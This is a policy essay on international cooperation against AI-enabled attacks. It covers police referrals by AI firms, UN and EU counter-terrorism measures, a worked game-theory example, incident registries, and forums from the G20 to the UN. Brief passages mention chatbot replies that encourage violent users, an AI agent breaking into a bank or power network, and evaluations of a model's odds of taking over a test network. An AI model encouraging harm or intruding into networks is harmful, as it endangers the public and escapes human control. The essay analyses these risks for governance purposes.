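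OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure, list of countries or count of arrests. OpenAI says the referrals help to disrupt violent plots. Outsiders would need to know how many referrals the police found to be groundless to check this claim. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to including such figures.

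Most referrals that have become public concern threats by individuals, and the two described here are not terrorism cases. A former Goldman Sachs analyst received eight years' probation for threats against a former girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a felony charge over violent ideas she described to Claude.

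In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after receiving information from OpenAI through the FBI. They accuse him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over the farmer's questions without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo. If so, the omission is a serious fault, because a chatbot's replies can encourage a user, as the Windsor case showed, and a court needs to see both sides of the conversation to judge it.

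Some lawyers want to take the decision about whether to report a threat away from companies. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a law that would require companies to report clear threats and have an independent panel of experts decide the difficult cases. The panel could make decisions more consistent, but it would have to answer within hours.

The reporting duty could also flood the police with reports. US law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. That material is illegal in itself, whereas a violent message may be fiction, anger or a plan. A company that can be fined for failing to report but not for a false report is likely to report almost everything.

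These measures don't reach people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Police have to find them through older methods, such as informants, purchase records and reports from worried relatives.

### What states have agreed

| Measure | Binding? | What it asks for | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council resolution 1373 (2001) | Yes, on all states | Making it a crime to finance or support terrorism | Many states changed their laws; the text doesn't mention AI |
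| UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy | No | Among much else, considering measures against terrorist use of AI | Unknown, because nobody formally reviews whether states carry it out |
| UN training in AI for counter-terrorism | No | Better and more lawful use of AI by police | Projects support 13 states; no published effect on attacks |
| Christchurch Call | No | Keeping terrorist material offline | Closer crisis cooperation; a chatbot safety test in development |
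| EU one-hour rule | Yes, on platforms that serve the EU | Removing terrorist material within an hour of an official order | At least 349 orders by the end of 2023 |

The General Assembly adopted the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy in 2006 and renewed it by consensus until 1 July 2026, when the United States forced a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* (2026) records 140 states in favour, three against (the United States, Israel and Argentina) and one abstention, by Japan, which said it had meant to vote yes.

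The review achieved less than the vote suggests. Saul (2026), in *A House Divided*, explains that states couldn't agree on changes and readopted the 2023 text. The AI clause in that text therefore predates the plots of 2025 and 2026. The clause asks states to "consider" measures, and lists AI alongside 3D printing, virtual assets and drones. Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* dates the last substantial update to 2021. The next review is due in 2029.

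The UN's practical work is narrower. UNICRI, its crime research institute, and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism run two EU-funded projects with INTERPOL. UNICRI's *Building Operational Capacities for the Use of AI in Counter-Terrorism* (2025) says the projects support 13 countries. UNICRI's *AI-POL* page describes one project, which trains police leaders in five countries and is preparing guidance on using AI against terrorism.

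New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in May 2019, two months after the attack. Governments and companies that join promise to cooperate, but face no penalty if they do nothing. Its foundation is developing a test of how chatbots handle conversations about radicalisation, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*.

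Of the measures in the table, only the EU rule gives platforms a deadline backed by a penalty. Since June 2022, a national authority in any member state has been able to order a platform to remove terrorist material within one hour. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The hour starts when the platform receives the order, so a video may circulate for days beforehand. The rule covers material that platforms store and make available to the public, so it does not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

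By the end of 2023, the European Commission had counted 349 orders, all issued by authorities in six countries. This may mean that the threat of an order persuades platforms to act early, or that most authorities rarely use the power.

### Who decides what counts as terrorism

States have been negotiating a general treaty on terrorism since 1996 without agreeing on a definition. They disagree mainly over whether it should cover armed resistance to foreign occupation and the actions of states' own armed forces. In July's debate, Mexico's delegate blamed the gap for "legal vagueness and fragmentation". Those who think the gap matters less point to the narrower treaties that already cover hijackings, bombings, hostage-taking and terrorist financing. These treaties let states cooperate against such acts without agreeing on a general definition of terrorism.

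That reply is largely convincing for referrals to the police. A plan to bomb a railway station is a crime whatever its motive, so a developer doesn't have to decide whether the planner is a terrorist. The reply works badly for propaganda, because a company has to decide whose speeches to remove. GIFCT began its database with groups on the UN's sanctions list, which gave its members a standard that no single government controlled. But that list concentrates on al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their associates, and it did not cover most far-right violence. GIFCT later extended the database to attackers' own videos and manifestos, whatever their ideology.

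The lack of a definition also leaves governments free to call their critics terrorists. In 2022 Russia put Meta, the owner of Facebook, on its official list of terrorists and extremists. A detector that searches 100 million users for bomb plots could search for strike organisers if someone changed its target. According to Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, the United States proposed a shorter text during the UN negotiations that dropped references to privacy, surveillance and human rights while keeping or expanding provisions on AI, biometrics and watch lists. The US delegate called the existing text "bloated" and "outdated" and said it "lacks focus". Saul agrees that a shorter text would be reasonable, but objects to those cuts. He has a stake in the matter, because the US draft also removed mentions of his post.

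Defenders of the UN's approach reply that the final text kept its human rights language and that training teaches police to use AI lawfully. Training can help a police force that wants to obey the law, but it won't restrain a government that intends to abuse these tools. Companies can do more by limiting referrals to cases of threatened violence, requiring a judge's order before giving a government anything else, and publishing how many requests they refuse from each country. But a company may find it hard to refuse if it has employees in the country whom the government can arrest.

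The base-rate problem won't deter such a government either, because 100,000 false alerts may help it frighten its critics, even though police trying to prevent attacks would consider them a failure. Developers should therefore keep control of what their detectors look for, and never give any government the full list of people the detectors flag.

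## Choosing a form of cooperation that states will keep to

States have argued over how to define terrorism since 1996, while running a common system of aviation safety throughout. They can evidently cooperate on a dangerous technology without agreeing on much else. Whether they keep to an agreement depends largely on whether they can check each other's compliance and on what a state loses by leaving.

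### Six obstacles

Attribution, or proving who carried out an attack, can take years. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had planted clues pointing to North Korea, and US prosecutors did not charge six Russian intelligence officers until October 2020. An agreement to punish attacks would have been useless for those 32 months. AI may lengthen the wait, because many groups now run the same free AI agent software and leave similar traces.

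Secrecy hinders cooperation even between allies. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the United States classifies the process that decides which models its testing framework covers, so a friendly government could not write matching rules.

Rivals often have other reasons for talking. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, supports AI safety talks with China partly because they reveal Chinese vulnerabilities. Without the talks, she warned, Washington could not understand those vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read her remarks too, which gives them a reason to share less.

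Capacity is unequal even among rich countries, and governments that cannot influence decisions about access to frontier models have little to bargain with. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that Europeans had no say in the American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and no right to appeal it.

Legal terms differ as well. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that experts don't agree on how to distinguish "frontier", "advanced" and "general-purpose" models. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside the Californian law. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On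 AI* shows that the two countries don't even use the same name for their new talks, which are the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

The last obstacle is that states often can't check whether others comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme while a party to it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Their competitors, and China, have no independent way to confirm this. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that month that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort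 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### A safeguard that one absentee can ruin

Some safeguards fail if a single state stays out. If ten states agree to block the release of open-weight models above a certain hacking ability, one release anywhere defeats the agreement.

Suppose each of the ten states contributes 2 units to such a safeguard and gains 5 units from it only if all ten contribute. A state that joins gives up 2 for certain and gains 5 with probability p, the chance that all nine others contribute. Joining is worthwhile only if 5p − 2 > 0, so p must exceed 40 percent.

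If each of the other nine states is 90 percent reliable, and their failures are unrelated, p is 0.9^9, or 39 percent. Each state then expects to lose slightly by joining, so none joins. They go without the safeguard even though none of them wants to cheat and each would be 3 better off if all ten joined. At 91 percent reliability, p would be 43 percent and they would all join.

| Change | Chance that all the others take part | Expected gain from joining |
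|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | −0.06 |
| Assurance: inspections raise each state's reliability to 97% | 76% | 1.80 |
| Assurance: states get their money back unless all ten join | 39% | 1.16 |
| Aid: donors raise three weak states' reliability to 99% | 52% | 0.58 |
| A group of four, with the full benefit of 5 | 73% | 1.65 |
| A group of four, with a benefit of only 3 | 73% | 0.19 |

Inspections help most here, and each state could contribute up to 1.80 towards them and still be better off. The refund works without any increase in trust, because a state no longer risks anything by joining. Treaties often have a similar rule. The UN cybercrime convention, for example, binds no one until 40 states have ratified it. But a refund can't reverse losses that have already happened; for example, a company that has held back a model for a year can't recover that year.

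Aid can be a good investment for the donor. The seven stronger states could together spend about 4 on aid to the three weaker ones before it cost them more than it was worth. That money could pay for investigators or for engineers to install patches.

A smaller group works only if it keeps enough of the benefit. Four states break even if they keep about 2.74 of the original benefit of 5. Four countries that warn one another about intrusions probably keep most of the benefit, since each warning is useful whether or not a fifth country joins. But if the four agree to restrict open-weight models and a developer in the fifth country publishes one, they keep almost none of it.

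The example's least realistic assumption is that the states decide independently. If nine governments are all waiting to see what the United States does, most of them could follow its decision, whether it signs or refuses.

### Why companies neglect joint response

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that a similar problem weakens AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each committed to stricter safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities, and have named who decides. They have planned much less for how they would work with cloud companies and infrastructure operators if prevention failed.

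Mengesha's explanation is that developers bear the costs of such planning while the benefits are spread across many others. If a developer spends $10 million on a standby response team that saves 1,000 banks and utilities $50,000 each, society gains a net $40 million but the developer loses $10 million. Firms also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and rivals.

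The explanation is plausible, but Mengesha doesn't measure how much companies underspend. It is also weaker where developers pay for the damage. If the SAFE AI Act became law and made a developer liable when its agent broke into a bank, the developer would have a much better reason to pay for the response team.

Mengesha's remedy is a registry in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do in each scenario, at what threshold and with what resources. For example, a developer might file that it would suspend a model within an hour of confirming that the model had entered a power company's network. The power company would then know that it needed a fallback ready within the hour. Firms that broke their promises could forfeit a bond. Mengesha admits that some would file impressive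 plans they can't carry out, so regular drills would matter more than the paperwork. Attackers would also want to see the plans, so perhaps only the participants and the authority would have access.

The paper cites a 2014 experiment on climate cooperation by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, and reports that cooperation collapses when people are unsure where a catastrophic threshold lies or what crossing it would do. The second claim is too strong, because in a 2012 experiment the same researchers found that people still cooperated when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, provided they knew where the threshold was. If that result applies to governments, negotiators should spend less time arguing about how dangerous AI is and more time defining a clear threshold, such as any intrusion into another country's power grid.

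### Are nuclear accidents and pandemics good models?

Mengesha takes the idea of a shared vocabulary from nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale rates incidents from 0 to 7, so that officials in other countries can interpret a report without arguing about terms. At Fukushima in March 2011, however, Japanese regulators first rated the accident 4, then 5, and took a month to reach 7, because they lacked the facts they needed to apply the scale. Officials using an AI incident scale would have the same problem in the first hours of an attack, so it should include a rating for "serious but not yet understood".

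Nuclear accidents are also much harder to hide. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. States adopted a treaty on early notification within five months, and each knew that its neighbours could detect an accident it tried to hide. They have no similar way to detect a stolen password. The nuclear analogy works best for training frontier models, which takes huge data centres that other countries can find, and works badly for models that anyone can download.

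Pandemics are closer to AI attacks because both spread through ordinary connections and have ambiguous early signs. Under the International Health Regulations, a state has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization if it may be an international emergency. But reporting honestly can harm the country that does it. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. A government that reports a dangerous failure in one of its country's AI models might expect other countries to ban that country's models. States could reduce that fear by promising not to restrict a country's products solely because it sent a warning.

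Mengesha accepts that countries' ability to carry out the health regulations lags behind their promises, and that older systems had decades to build trust, which AI governance does not have. The paper therefore concludes that states should begin now with imperfect arrangements. That is reasonable for warnings and drills, which do little harm if they work poorly. The argument is weaker for giving up an advantage, such as a lead in AI, in reliance on an arrangement nobody can verify.

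### What worked in aviation and against money laundering

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States did this in aviation through a treaty, but most of the penalties come from outside it.

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states set common standards through a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization. A state that can't meet a standard has to tell the others. The agency audits states' safety oversight, but it can't ground aircraft. The United States and the EU penalize countries with poor oversight by restricting their airlines. In December 2015, for instance, the FAA stopped Thai airlines from adding flights to the United States, and it didn't lift the restriction until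 2025.

Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell roughly fortyfold, from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and training account for some of the improvement, and nobody can say how many lives the treaty alone saved. Airlines also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because fear of flying reduces ticket sales.

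The international rules against money laundering are not legally binding. They are recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations. Governments review one another's compliance, and the task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. According to a 2021 IMF working paper, being listed reduces the money flowing into a country by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP on average, so finance ministers work hard to get off the list.

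This shows that a small group can create a worldwide standard without a treaty, but the results are poor. The UN's drug and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Governments learned to pass the right laws but caught few launderers. Banks also dropped honest customers in poor countries to avoid trouble, and some governments used the rules to harass charities.

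An AI version of the anti-money-laundering system would need a standard that auditors can test and a market too valuable for companies to lose. Banks and utilities could refuse to buy models whose developers fail the audit. The auditors should measure results, or AI companies may only become good at writing policies, as governments did with money laundering.

### Six forms of cooperation compared

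| Form | Example | Speed | Reach | Detail | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | UN cybercrime convention | Usually years, then ratification | Can be global | Often general, to suit everyone | Binding, but seldom with penalties |
| Small alliance | Five Eyes security guidance | Weeks or months | A few close partners | High | Loss of trust and shared intelligence |
| Technical standard-setter | ISO and IEC | Usually two to four years | Companies worldwide | Highest | None, until a law or contract requires the standard |
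| Bilateral arrangement | US–China incident channel | Days to announce, months to settle | Two states | Whatever both accept | Either side can retaliate or leave |
| Network of AI institutes | The network that first met in 2024 | 20 months to its first guidance | Ten members | High on testing | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | The Geneva meeting of July 2026 | Yearly | Every UN member | Low | None |

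States can agree on a treaty quickly if it commits them to very little. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Brookings reported that participants in the July policy meeting called it more of "an optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. Binding treaties can also leave out the hardest subjects. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, doesn't oblige states to apply it to national security.

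Standards are useful because they are detailed, but that detail takes a long time to write. In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency made four joint commitments on how they write AI standards, including closer attention to human rights, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). Europe's standards bodies approved their first standard in support of the AI Act only in summer 2026, about two years after the Act became law.

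A government choosing among these forms could start by asking how many states the safeguard needs. A warning needs only a sender and a receiver, so a bilateral line is enough. Limits on training the most capable models need the few countries that host the leading developers, above all the United States and China, and adding 150 others would slow the talks without making the limits much stronger. Catching criminals requires almost every country to cooperate, because a gang can operate from a single safe haven. A broad treaty suits that job, along with aid for police forces that can't keep up.

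### The network of AI institutes

The network of government testing institutes has survived a change of US administration, partly by narrowing its aims. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain coordinates the network. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but China and India do not belong.

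Members of the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had already tested AI agents together on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, as the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they finished their first guidance document in July 2026, covering how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable.

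Test results need to be comparable because differences in method can change the conclusion. If a model has a 30 percent chance of taking over a test network on each try, an institute that allows one try will report 30 percent, while one that allows ten tries and counts any success will report 97 percent. Two governments with those reports could easily believe that they were looking at different models.

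The institutes don't share everything. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold cyber test data and jailbreak details, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models on the test. National interests also play a part. NIST said in February that the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

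Membership in the network gives a government no power over any model. Each government decides what to do after a worrying test result, and Germany hasn't yet decided. Its National Security Council agreed in June to create an AI security institute, after a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against German banks. Four cities are competing to host it, but Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, considers the location far less important than settling the institute's mandate and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

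### The G7 and the G20

The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima process, a voluntary 2023 code for developers with a reporting system run by the OECD. Speakers at the July policy meeting discussed an update that draws on more data sources, as well as efforts to get countries to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents. Participants also counted a G7 open-source initiative and shared principles on AI's risks to children among the summer's successes. The incident categories are probably the most useful of these for infrastructure, because authorities in two countries can compare reports only if they sort incidents the same way.

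The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, so its agreements reach further. But the United States holds the presidency this year, and a White House official said before a September ministers' meeting in North Carolina that Washington would ask members not to create bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada indicated that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

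The ministers agreed on a statement with six themes and on the Carolina Principles, which call for investment in research and for "trusted technology adoption", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). One of the themes is standards, but none is safety or security. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan points out that governments cite its wording when they act at home. It can create useful institutions when its members want to, as it did with the Financial Stability Board in 2009. G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

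### The UN process and what governments want from it

The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all members can discuss it. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more dialogue. Brookings reports that in the consultations, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first.

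Poorer countries have good reasons for that ranking, because a government with no computing power and few specialists can't test a model or check what a supplier tells it. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, so poorer states do care about safety.

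China appeals to these countries directly. Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years when China's new AI governing body began work, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no Western country. China says the UN should have the central role in governing AI, but it set up this body outside the UN.

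The United States prefers partnerships it leads. Its main one, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals, and had 24 signatories after a June summit. Brookings reports that, after the US government's hold on Fable 5, many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. Kazakhstan has joined both camps.

The EU wants rules based on evidence from a panel free of outside influence, and it told the Geneva meeting that recent developments showed the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness", according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In September the European Commission went further and joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, in calling for mandatory testing before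 release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and a testing rule without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers.

In Barbados, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He is stepping down after a decade, so he won't be in office to press them. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical. A year is very little time to agree on inspections, which Washington and Beijing have given no public sign of accepting.

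Incident reporting is a more realistic place to start. The United States and China have agreed to a channel for it, the EU has asked for faster information sharing, and poorer states would get warnings they can't produce themselves. Washington should find a common reporting form easier to accept because it would need no new institution, and it would suit Beijing that the UN could circulate the form. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, and a two-page form with an agreed deadline would be a modest but useful first draft of that agreement.
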